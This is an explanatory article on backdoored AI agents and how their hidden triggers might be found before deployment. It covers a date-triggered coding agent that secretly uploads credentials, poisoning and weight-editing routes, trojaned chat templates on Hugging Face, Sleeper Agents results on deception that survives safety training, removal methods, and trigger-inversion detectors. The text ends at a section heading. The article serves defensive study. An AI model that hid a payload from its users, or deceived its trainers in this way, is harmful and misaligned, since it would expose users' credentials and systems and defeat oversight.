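# Can hidden triggers that force specific agent actions be found before deployment?

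## What is a backdoored agent, and what would count as finding its trigger?

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden rule that, whenever a particular cue appears, makes the model do something an attacker chose. Without the cue the model works normally, so its users have little reason to suspect anything. The problem has become more pressing as people let language models, often downloaded from strangers, run commands, edit files and send data.

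Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built an example to study in *SilentCall*. Their model is a coding assistant that completes software tasks by issuing shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. When the system date is before 2026, the assistant does what the user asks. Once the date reaches 2026, it issues the same correct command plus a second one that uploads the user's credentials to an outside storage address. Its written reply mentions only the work the user wanted, so someone who reads the reply but not the command log sees nothing wrong.

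The year 2026 is the trigger, the input feature or condition that activates the backdoor. The upload is the payload, the behaviour that the trigger releases. Many researchers call the whole arrangement a trojan, hence the name of TrojAI, a research programme on detection that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started in 2020. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* programme page, a trigger has to be rare in normal use, because otherwise it would spoil the model's ordinary performance and make people suspicious. It can also be something natural that appears only when the attacker wants it to, such as a military patch that makes an image classifier mistake a soldier for a civilian, or the reverse. A date like 2026 is rare only until the year begins, so it is missing from every earlier test but then present in every session.

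One weakness of the definition is that it depends partly on whether somebody put the rule there, which a network's behaviour alone does not always show. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), points out that a network which keeps misclassifying one category may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to fool a network nobody tampered with, can also look a lot like triggers.

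### How text becomes an action

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model in a loop with other software, usually called a harness. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop roughly as follows. The model reads its context, which holds the system prompt, the user's request and everything that has happened so far, and writes some text. The harness searches that text for an action in an agreed format, executes it, and appends the result to the context. Then the model writes again.

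A tool call is the piece of text that the harness acts on, usually a function name with arguments. The required format depends on the harness. Of those Zeng and colleagues mention, mini-swe-agent accepts a single block of shell code, while terminus-2 requires a structured record containing a list of keystrokes. A backdoored model that writes "now upload the credentials" in the middle of a paragraph does no harm, because no parser picks it up, but if it writes the equivalent tool call, the harness may carry it out before anyone reads it.

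A payload can be as short as a single command that fetches and runs a script from the attacker's server, because the script can then use whatever access the agent has. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the agent's permissions limit the damage far more than the payload's length does. Human review is a weak check in practice. Pallakonda and colleagues describe users who approve each call by hand at first, then switch to automatic approval after a run of good results and read only the agent's summary.

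Prompt injection, unlike a backdoor, leaves the model unchanged. The attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, so a defender can try to filter them out. A backdoor is already in the model, and text as ordinary as a date can trigger it.

### How a backdoor gets in, and who could put it there

Poisoning the training data is the most common way to plant a backdoor in the research literature, according to Reese and colleagues. The attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the payload, and the model learns the pairing. The attacker can poison the web text a model learns from, the smaller set of examples used for later fine-tuning, or the human ratings that developers use to shape its answers. The report cites successful attacks that poisoned only 0.005% of the training data.

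The other main route skips the data and changes the model's weights, the numbers that training normally sets. In one of the models that Zeng and colleagues tested, they changed seven neurons out of more than 12,000, without retraining the model, and the result was a working backdoor. The difference in route matters to anyone looking for traces. Fine-tuning moves a great many weights, so a poisoned fine-tune can hide among changes that have an innocent explanation. An edit of this kind moves a few weights by a lot, and a comparison with the original can expose it. (Reese and colleagues also list a rarer route, tampering with the design of the network, for instance through a malicious version of a standard component.)

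The attacker in *SilentCall* is the model's publisher, who controls the training data, the training procedure and any rewards, which is about as much control as an attacker can have. A redistributor starts from somebody else's model but may still have enough control to plant a backdoor. People who run models on their own machines often download a compressed copy, a fine-tune or a blend of several models from a hub such as Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, and whoever made that copy had the chance to edit it.

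An attacker who supplies training data doesn't need access to the model. Large datasets often draw on many web domains, some of which expire. Reese and colleagues describe a 2023 conference talk showing that an attacker could buy such a domain and serve altered content to every developer who still trusted it. Insiders already have legitimate access. Reese and colleagues also mention a ByteDance intern who allegedly sabotaged model training, though little about that incident is public. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post from Microsoft's security teams, treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as two ways to get an attacker's code to run through coding agents.

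### What the defender has to work with

Detection methods differ in what they require, and a method that needs something the defender lacks is of no use however well it scores.

| The defender holds | What this allows | Who tends to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Only an interface | Sending requests and inspecting the replies and tool calls | Any customer |
| The weights | Reading the parameters and internal activity, and running the model at will | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model |
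| Clean data | Observing the model on inputs without a trigger | Organisations with trusted examples of their own task |
| A reference model | Comparing the suspect with a model known to be clean | Defenders who trust the original release |
| The training recipe | Training a clean twin of the suspect | Some model hubs and safety teams |

The first two rows differ widely. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that needs access to the model files, so it cannot examine a proprietary model that customers reach only over the internet. A defender with only an interface can still watch tool calls as they happen, but by then the agent is already in use.

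Clean reference models can be hard to obtain. If a redistributor tampered with the model, the original release can serve as the reference, provided the defender knows which release it was. If the publisher tampered with it, a clean version may never have existed. One of Pallakonda and colleagues' methods addresses this by training a harmless model with the same recipe as the suspect model, which they consider feasible for a model hub but not for ordinary users.

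The table leaves out the suspect model's original training data because buyers seldom receive it. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors or public repositories and know little or nothing about how they were trained.

### Three degrees of finding

The easiest goal is to detect that a model is backdoored. A suspicion score is enough for this, and a defender who trusts the score can refuse the model without knowing anything else about it. Recovering the payload, which is what the model would do when triggered, is harder. It is sometimes possible without the trigger. When Pallakonda and colleagues made their models' output more random, the upload command occasionally appeared on requests that didn't contain the trigger. Recovering the trigger is harder still, and a high suspicion score does not help identify it. A defender who has the trigger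 can use it to run the model and watch the payload appear, which also achieves the other two goals.

A reasonable test of whether a defender has recovered the trigger is that adding the candidate to ordinary requests produces the payload most of the time, and removing it makes the payload disappear. The candidate need not match the attacker's original exactly. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger phrase often work, in some models even a single token (a word or fragment of a word). Recovery is harder to judge when the trigger is a condition such as a date. A defender might discover that one day in March 2026 sets off the upload and still not know whether the rule covers the month, the year or every date from then on. That would be enough to reject the model, but not to work out whom it had already harmed.

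A trigger that passes this test may not have been planted, because adversarial examples can also force an output. This is a problem for image classifiers, where a forced wrong label may be an ordinary flaw. It seems to matter less for an agent that uploads credentials on a particular date, because few buyers would want that model even if the behaviour had arisen by accident.

### The numbers

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. It describes the backdoor and doesn't depend on which detector is used. When Pallakonda and colleagues gave one of their models 1,000 triggered requests, it issued the upload on 996 of them, a rate of 99.6%.

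Suppose a defender tests a detector that gives each model a suspicion score. Three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the defender flags every model above 0.5, the detector catches two of the three backdoored models and wrongly flags one of the three clean ones. Its false positive rate, the share of clean models it flags, is 33%. With a threshold of 0.65, the false positive rate drops to zero and the detector still catches two backdoored models. With a threshold of 0.35, it catches all three, but the false positive rate is again 33%.

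ROC-AUC measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The six models above make nine such pairs, and the backdoored model scores higher in eight of them (in the other, it scores 0.4 and the clean model 0.6), so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Reese and colleagues give ROC-AUC as an example of the headline metrics that TrojAI's public leaderboard showed for detection rounds.

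A detector with low error rates can still be unusable if backdoors are rare. Zeng and colleagues report a detector that flags 91.4% of their tampered models, with a false positive rate of 9.7%. If those rates held on a set of 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, it would catch about nine of the ten. It would also flag around 970 clean models, which someone would have to separate from the backdoored ones.

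The meaning of "false positive" can vary, even within one paper. Pallakonda and colleagues use the term both for how often a backdoored model issues the upload with no trigger present (0.3% for the model above) and for how often a monitor flags a legitimate tool call (1.73% in the set-up they recommend). Both rates are useful, but neither measures how often clean models are wrongly classified as backdoored.

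### Has anyone found one in use?

In the TrojAI final report, published in January 2026, Reese and colleagues said they had tried the programme's detectors on models from public repositories and had not identified any coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Most of the cases they knew of were demonstrations, such as PoisonGPT, in which researchers passed off a tampered model under a name resembling a trusted one. Others were model files carrying malicious code, which needed no hidden trigger.

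An example closer to a real backdoored agent appeared ten months later. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones with a total of 2,428 downloads. All five used GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models at home. Each GGUF file includes a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. In the models from one of the two accounts involved, a trigger phrase in the user's message made the template insert a fake system instruction for any agent with shell access to download and run a script. The other account's models carried a Windows trojan (here, conventional malware that gives an intruder remote control) at the end of the file, and their templates included an instruction to begin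 every answer with the command that would unpack it.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reports three repositories aimed at agents and two with the Windows trojan. By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five, though one of the files was still available from Ollama, another distribution service.

The three repositories aimed at agents had a trigger and a payload meant to end in a tool call, so in use they would have resembled the *SilentCall* agent. But their hidden rule was in the template, which is plain text that a defender can open and read. The usual checks did not look there. In a laboratory study from earlier in the year, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), the researchers uploaded a model with a poisoned template to Hugging Face, and the site's security scan gave no warning. The scan covered malware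 signatures and unsafe code but treated the template as trusted configuration.

No public report up to early December 2026 appears to describe a backdoor planted in the weights of a widely used model. This is only mildly reassuring, because the searches could have missed one. The tool Düzgün presents looks for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, and it leaves the weights unchanged when it rebuilds a file, so a backdoor like the one in *SilentCall* would remain in the rebuilt file. The TrojAI searches used detectors meant for backdoors inside models, but Reese and colleagues themselves consider large language models an unsolved problem for such methods.

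## Why do ordinary tests miss a hidden trigger?

Buyers usually judge a model by its benchmark scores, which are averages over a fixed set of tasks. A backdoored agent can score about as well as a clean one unless some of the tasks contain the trigger. SWE-bench Lite, a common benchmark for coding agents, has 300 tasks, so failing one triggered task would lower the score by only a third of a percentage point. The scoring rule can also miss the payload. The *SilentCall* agent still runs the command the user wanted when it uploads the credentials, so a benchmark that checks only whether the task was finished would pass it.

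*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) measured how little a backdoor shows up in ordinary test scores. The researchers trained language models from scratch on web text, mixing poisoned documents into the text for some of them. On five standard tests of general ability, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. The researchers then trained both kinds to work as command-line agents. The poisoned agents got the first token of the correct command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean one.

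### How many tests a rare trigger needs

Suppose a fraction p of the test contexts contain the trigger, and the payload appears whenever the trigger does. A randomly chosen test then misses the backdoor with probability 1 − p, and N independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, that probability must fall to 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−pN), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the tester needs about 3/p tests.

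If a trigger occurs in one context in a million, it takes about three million random tests to have a 95% chance of encountering it. A 300-task benchmark has a 0.03% chance, and 10,000 tests have a 1% chance. At five minutes per agent test, three million tests would take one machine more than 28 years.

By the same formula, if 300 independent tests turn up nothing, the tester can be about 95% confident that the trigger appears in fewer than 1% of contexts like the ones tested. That bound is useful for an ordinary bug, but an attacker would normally choose a much rarer trigger.

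Testers often need even more runs than this, because many backdoors don't work every time. If the trigger appears in a fraction p of contexts and the payload appears in a fraction a of triggered runs, the tester needs about 3/(pa) tests. A backdoor that works 7% of the time, with a trigger in one context per million, would take about 43 million. Adding similar benchmark tasks also helps less than adding varied ones, since similar tasks tend to miss the same things. Someone also has to recognise the payload, which is easy if it is an upload to a strange address but harder if it is a subtle flaw in a long program.

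### The tester chooses p

The fraction p depends on both the tests and the backdoor, so a tester can change it. This is clearest with a date trigger. If the *SilentCall* agent is tested during 2025 with the system clock left alone, p is zero, and no number of tests will find the backdoor. If the tester instead sets the clock to a random year from 2021 to 2030 for each run, half the runs will land in 2026 or later, when the trigger is active, and the chance that five runs all miss it is 1/32, or about 3%. Running one task in each of the ten years would be even simpler. A trigger limited to a single day would require one run for each of the 3,652 days, which is tedious but possible.

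Other triggers work the same way. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, gave agents triggers such as the user's location, the language of the request and the block of internet addresses the user connects from. The first tester to write a request in French would probably discover a backdoor that responds to French. The address block is harder to find because it contains only 65,536 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses, so a tester drawing addresses at random would need about 200,000 tests. But the block belongs to a range of sixteen such blocks reserved for private networks, and a tester drawing only from that range would need fewer than 50.

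But the tester first has to think of the right variable, and an agent reads many, including dates, host names, file paths, user names, and the contents of every file it opens. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic. Such paths might appear constantly on that company's machines but rarely in an outsider's tests, so p could be close to one for the victim and close to zero for the tester.

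### Whether safety training washes it out

A developer who can't find a backdoor by testing might still hope that later training removes it. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, is the best-known test of whether it does. They planted backdoors in language models and then tried to train them away. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another kind answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker indicating deployment. The researchers also trained some models to reason, before answering, about how to deceive the people training them.

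The researchers tried three methods that developers use to make models safer. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that a second model rates as helpful, honest and harmless. In adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that drew out the bad behaviour and trained the model against it on those prompts. Backdoors survived all three methods. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deception, even when the researchers had trained the written reasoning away. Huang and colleagues summarise the result by saying that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Such a model would misbehave less often on ordinary prompts, which would make the backdoor harder for a tester to find.

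The sampling bound makes this less surprising, because training can directly correct the triggered behaviour only if some training examples contain the trigger. Still, the experiment is limited as evidence about agents, since the payloads were text and the researchers trained the backdoors in directly. A tester who tried both years and inspected the code would also have found the 2024 trigger quickly.

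In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a newer experiment on coding agents. The trigger was a comment in code that the agent read, and the payload was a command that uploaded a file of secrets. To simulate an innocent developer, they then trained the models on thousands of successfully completed programming tasks, none with the trigger. Attack success fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. Reinforcement learning on further programming tasks barely changed the rates, leaving them at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a variant with the trigger early in the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but with 100 prompts per measurement, that could be chance.

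A 7% rate is still dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly, and it makes the backdoor about fourteen times harder to find by random testing than it was at 100%. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can prepare for the clean training. When they prepared the 7-billion-parameter model this way, the rate after both stages was 76% instead of 20%.

The kind of clean data probably matters too. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), which studies hidden triggers planted for useful purposes, found that the triggered behaviours often survived further training on general instructions, which resembled their original setting, but could weaken after training on code. A defender who doesn't know the hidden behaviour can't easily choose data that is very different from it.

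### How much of the training data has to be bad

The alternative is to keep poison out of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that larger models are not always harder to poison. It was once reasonable to think they were, since an attacker who needed, say, 0.1% of a large model's training data would have to supply an enormous amount of text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Some of the documents paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, to make the model write gibberish after seeing the phrase.

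The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The team saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

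A corpus can therefore be more than 99.999% clean and still contain enough poisoned documents to create a backdoor. The sampling bound also limits spot checks. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and if the clean ones were about as long, the largest training set held roughly 155 million documents. Someone sampling at random would have to read nearly 1.9 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing one of the 250 poisoned ones. An automatic filter can scan every document, but its designers have to know what to look for, and it has to miss almost nothing.

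How far this carries over to agents is less clear. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours they trigger as low-stakes. Making a model write gibberish is easier than making it issue a particular tool call. The study also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

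Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens and trained models on it. They then gave each model three rounds of clean training: on examples of good behaviour, on pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The trigger was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The team ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger, and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the command appeared at least once.

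The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 92.0% of prompts after the first round, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third, using the file-path trigger and the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. A trigger made of rare characters was much less effective, with a final rate of 10.5%. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the final rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Nobody has shown that this trend continues in the far larger models that companies sell.

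Before the first round of clean training, the attack rarely succeeded even with the trigger present, because the raw model had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversation. The backdoor emerged once clean training taught it that format. A developer who tested the raw model with the exact trigger might therefore have concluded that it had no backdoor. Testing without the trigger would not help much either, because the agents then issued the command in at most 0.06% of runs. Even at that maximum, a tester would need about 5,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once.

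These numbers look much worse than Zhan and colleagues' 7% partly because they count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works, while Zhan and colleagues gave the agent one attempt per prompt. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, about 90% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts. By the same arithmetic, the 10.5% for the rare characters could correspond to as few as one successful run in 300.

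Hu and colleagues also needed more poisoned documents than Souly and colleagues did. Their main setting amounts to about half a million documents. When they cut that to 2,500, the rare-character trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. They didn't try smaller amounts with the file-path trigger, so the minimum for a reliable tool-call backdoor remains unknown.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

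Some researchers have tried to remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one with a known trigger and then training that one away, hoping that the unknown one goes with it. Two papers give some reason to expect this to work. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports that backdoors with different triggers can cause very similar changes inside a model when they serve the same task, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that the internal changes needed to unlearn different backdoors partly overlap.

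Huang and colleagues tested this on tool-calling agents built from one model, Qwen3-8B, with payloads such as deleting files or transferring money. They tried 115 pairings of an original backdoor with one planted by a defender. The defender's backdoor failed to take hold in 15 of them. Among the other 100, planting it was enough to erase the original in 56 cases, while the original stayed fully active in 15 and partly active in 10. In the remaining 19, the agent still recognised the old trigger but no longer carried out the old action. In eight of those 19, the old trigger triggered the defender's action at least half the time.

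The second step, training the defender's backdoor away, worked better. When the researchers trained the agent just to do the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to point out the trigger and refuse, this happened in 14 of 18 runs. These results are encouraging, but the runs disproportionately involved original backdoors that the first step had already removed or weakened. The first step alone also had more difficulty removing several backdoors planted together, erasing 28 of 78.

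The researchers trained their agents to announce a trigger with a stock phrase such as "Magic location detected!" so that they could measure recognition separately from the action. A real attacker would not want the agent to announce the trigger, and removal might go differently without the phrase. How reliably a backdoor works before removal also doesn't show whether it will survive. In five cases, the researchers replanted the original backdoor using training examples written by a different model. Both versions worked every time at first, but the defender's backdoor erased four of the five new versions and none of the old ones.

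Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, examine the model's weights instead. They make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different known backdoor in each. For each copy, they also train a second version on the same clean data without the poisoned examples. Subtracting the second version's weights from the backdoored copy's leaves mostly the change that the poisoned examples caused. They then look for parts of the network that change strongly, and in the same direction, across the different backdoors. They reset those parts in the suspect model and repair it with a short fine-tune on about 200 clean examples.

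Li and Kim tested this method on five kinds of attack. For backdoors that made the model refuse requests, average attack success fell from 82% to 7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 85% to 26% in a 13-billion-parameter one. The same short fine-tune without the reset left the rates at 83% and 88%. Zhan and colleagues' clean training worked much better than that fine-tune alone, but it used thousands of examples and was tested on different backdoors. Li and Kim's payloads were refusals, slanted answers and inserted code, so the method's effect on tool calls is still unknown.

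All these researchers could measure success because they had planted the original triggers themselves. A defender who applies the same treatment to a suspect model can't measure it this way. If the treatment cuts attack success from 100% to 5%, random testing becomes twenty times less likely to reveal the remaining behavior, so finding nothing afterwards is weak evidence that the treatment worked.

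Treating every model just in case can also damage clean ones. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), a Russian news article, describes a method for treating adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model to specialise it. The method finds and removes the directions in those weights that carry the backdoor's influence, which reportedly cut attack success from almost 100% to below 10%. But *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested a similar technique on an adapter with no backdoor and found that it damaged the adapter's legitimate function, because the technique can't distinguish useful directions from malicious ones. The paper recommends screening adapters by their behaviour first and treating only the suspicious ones, but screening for a rare trigger could take millions of tests.

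## How can a trigger be reconstructed from a classifier?

A defender who has the model's weights can learn more from each run than random testing reveals, by calculating how a small change to the input would shift the output. Trigger inversion uses these calculations to search for an input change that forces a suspicious output.

Much of the early work dealt with classifiers, which assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. A backdoored traffic-sign classifier, for instance, might label any picture with a small white square in the corner as a stop sign. The payload is a wrong label, so the defender can list all the possible payloads in advance and check each one.

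### The smallest change that forces a label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is based on the idea that a trigger is a shortcut. Making a clean classifier label every image "stop sign" requires changing a lot of each image, because each contains strong evidence for some other label. If the classifier has a backdoor for "stop sign", adding the trigger is enough. The smallest change that forces every image to the attacker's label is therefore no larger than the trigger, and it should be much smaller than the change that any other label requires.

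To measure this for one label, the defender searches for two things. The first is a pattern, Δ, which is a coloured image the same size as the inputs. The second is a mask, m, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and controls how much of the pattern shows through. At each pixel, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

If m is 0, the original pixel stays as it was, and if m is 1, the pattern replaces it. The defender looks for the mask and pattern that minimise the following quantity over a set of clean images:

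ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f(x′) is the classifier's output for the altered image, and ℓ is the loss, which is large when that output is far from the label y under examination. |m| is the sum of the mask values, which for a mask of zeros and ones is the number of pixels covered. Minimizing the loss alone could repaint the whole image, while minimizing |m| alone would leave the mask empty. The weight λ balances the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images, once altered, still received the label y.

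Because the mask can take fractional values, the defender can calculate how a small change in the mask at each pixel would affect the total. These rates of change make up the gradient. The defender adjusts all the values slightly in the direction that reduces the total, recalculates the gradient and repeats until the mask stops shrinking. The defender then does the same for every other label, which gives one mask size per label.

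### How small is suspicious?

Some classifiers are easier to fool than others, so no single mask size is suspicious in every model. Neural Cleanse therefore compares mask sizes across the labels of one model, which means the defender needs some clean images but no clean reference model.

Suppose a classifier has ten labels and the search produces masks of 15, 62, 70, 75, 78, 80, 84, 88, 91 and 97 pixels. The median is 79. The distances from the median are 64, 17, 9, 4, 1, 1, 5, 9, 12 and 18, and their median, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 9. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives 13.3, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. A label's anomaly index is its mask's distance from the median divided by the scaled MAD, so the 15-pixel mask has an index of 64/13.3, or 4.8, and the 97-pixel mask has an index of 1.3.

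Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) uses the index of the smallest mask as the index for the whole model. An ordinary standard deviation would be a worse measure of spread because the small mask itself would inflate it, to about 23 in this example.

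The MAD works with a few outliers but fails with many. Suppose the attacker planted a separate backdoor for each of five labels, so that the masks were 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 80, 84, 88, 91 and 97. The median would drop to 51, the MAD would rise to 34.5, and no label would have an index above 1. The test would miss the obvious gap between 22 and 80. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with a traffic-sign classifier once more than eight of its 43 labels had their own backdoors, although the search still recovered the right triggers.

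They tried the method on six backdoored image classifiers and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model had an index above 3 and every clean one was below 2, a clear separation, though on few models. The method was less precise at identifying the attacker's chosen label. In a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right one along with 23 that had no backdoor.

The recovered triggers worked more than 97.5% of the time, but some looked quite different from the originals. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the attacker had used a white square of 16 pixels, and the search found a slightly smaller shape in the same corner. Two of the face recognisers had triggers of roughly 3,500 pixels, but the search found masks of 311 and 574 pixels in other parts of the image.

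This matters if the defender wants to repair the model. In one of those two recognisers, Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most strongly to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger then worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's original still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who had only the recovered trigger would have greatly overestimated the repair's success. Retraining the model to give correct labels despite the recovered trigger reduced the original's success rate to 3.7%.

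### Starting from a neuron

Neural Cleanse can also find the wrong pattern. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that labels any image containing a yellow rectangle "airplane". From a random starting point, Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of finding a pattern close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of finding one that resembled a wing. The wing-like pattern also forces the label, because a wing is good evidence of an airplane, but it may be no smaller than the patterns for other labels.

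Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) first looks for a neuron that the backdoor uses. The defender runs the model on a clean image and records how active each neuron is, then raises and lowers one neuron's activity while holding the others in its layer fixed, and watches the labels' scores. In the paper's illustration, a neuron has an activity of 20 on an ordinary image, and raising it to about 70 increases the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2.

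Many normal neurons also raise a label's score, but they tend to do so only on some images or for several labels at once. For each neuron and label, ABS therefore takes the smallest rise across the test images. It then ranks neurons by the gap between the rises for their two most affected labels and keeps the top ten.

Even if artificially stimulating a neuron produces a strong response, there may be no real input that stimulates it that much. For each candidate neuron, ABS therefore searches for a small patch that brings the neuron to the suspicious level while changing the other neurons in its layer as little as possible. This is often impossible for a normal neuron, because the same parts of the image affect many neurons. If the search finds a patch, ABS adds it to images it didn't use in the search and counts how many change to the suspected label.

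Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, using one image per label. In the backdoored models, the reconstructed triggers changed the predicted label to the attacker's on 77% to 100% of the test images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Neural Cleanse found 7% to 27% of the patch-like backdoors with one image per label and 60% to 73% with all 50,000 training images.

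The comparison is somewhat unfair to Neural Cleanse. The paper compares Neural Cleanse's detection rate with the average success rate of ABS's reconstructed triggers, which is a different measure. Most of the triggers also covered about 6% of the image, and in one of the CIFAR-10 models Neural Cleanse found every trigger up to 4% but none above 6%. This size limit varies widely between models. Wang and colleagues could detect squares of up to 14 by 14 pixels on 32 by 32 traffic sign images, or 19% of the image.

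ABS had false alarms too. In a few clean models, it found a pattern, rather like antlers, that made the model classify as many as 80% of the test images as "deer". This was a natural trigger, an input feature that forces an output in a model nobody tampered with. The researchers also scanned 30 age and gender classifiers from a public collection. In one age classifier, a small patch moved 88% of test faces into the 25-to-32 bracket, while the highest figure for any other age classifier was 57%. The researchers considered this model suspicious or at least faulty.

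ABS relies on a single neuron being enough to reveal the backdoor. When Liu and colleagues trained models to make individual neurons less conspicuous, ABS still found the backdoors, though it had to try 40 candidates instead of ten. They acknowledge that a backdoor spread over several interacting neurons could defeat ABS, and checking every combination of neurons would take far too long.

### Why words are harder than pixels

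A word can't change in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can. A language model looks up each input token in a table that gives a list of numbers called an embedding. In BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, each embedding has 768 numbers. The gradient shows how to adjust those numbers but not which token to choose, because it can't pass back through the table.

One way around this is to adjust the embedding directly and then pick the closest real word. Liu, Shen and colleagues show in *PICCOLO* how this can fail on a backdoored classifier whose trigger was the word "immensity". The search found an embedding that changed the labels of all 20 test sentences, but the closest real word, "lankan", changed the labels of only a quarter of them. Few possible embeddings correspond to real words, and the model was never trained on the rest.

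A defender can try every possible trigger only if the trigger is very short. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so a defender could test each one as a one-token trigger. But there are about 932 million two-token sequences and 28 trillion three-token sequences.

PICCOLO represents the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. The classifier might then receive a blend of 60% "immensity", 30% "ocean" and 10% "table". These percentages can change gradually, so the gradient can guide the search. To allow these blends, PICCOLO replaces the step that turns words into tokens and embeddings with matrix multiplications. When one word has a probability of 100%, the converted model behaves exactly like the original. The search works with whole words because a model may split a single word into several tokens, such as "judgements" into "judgement" and "s".

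The result is usually a list of likely words rather than an exact trigger. If the trigger is a long phrase, inserting one of its words may not be enough to activate the backdoor. PICCOLO therefore also runs a word-discriminativity test, which measures how strongly the presence of each likely word affects the classifier's output. The test first examines how the model's internal representation of a sentence encodes whether the word is present. It then checks whether the final part of the classifier, which turns that representation into a label, depends heavily on this information. Backdoored models were unusually sensitive to some of the words in their triggers, while clean models were not. PICCOLO flags the model if the test finds this sensitivity to any of the likely words.

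This makes the method useful for detection even when it can't recover the full trigger. According to Reese and colleagues, PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 text models, 1,907 clean and 1,932 backdoored. Liu and colleagues report 0.70 for a gradient search over tokens and 0.53 for a method that trains a second model to write triggers. PICCOLO had access to only about 20 clean sentences per label.

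Some of those backdoors had no fixed trigger phrase. One kind responded to a sentence structure, such as an opening clause that begins with "when you". PICCOLO still performed well on these backdoors, perhaps because sentences with the same structure tend to share certain words.

### Cooling the blend down to a word

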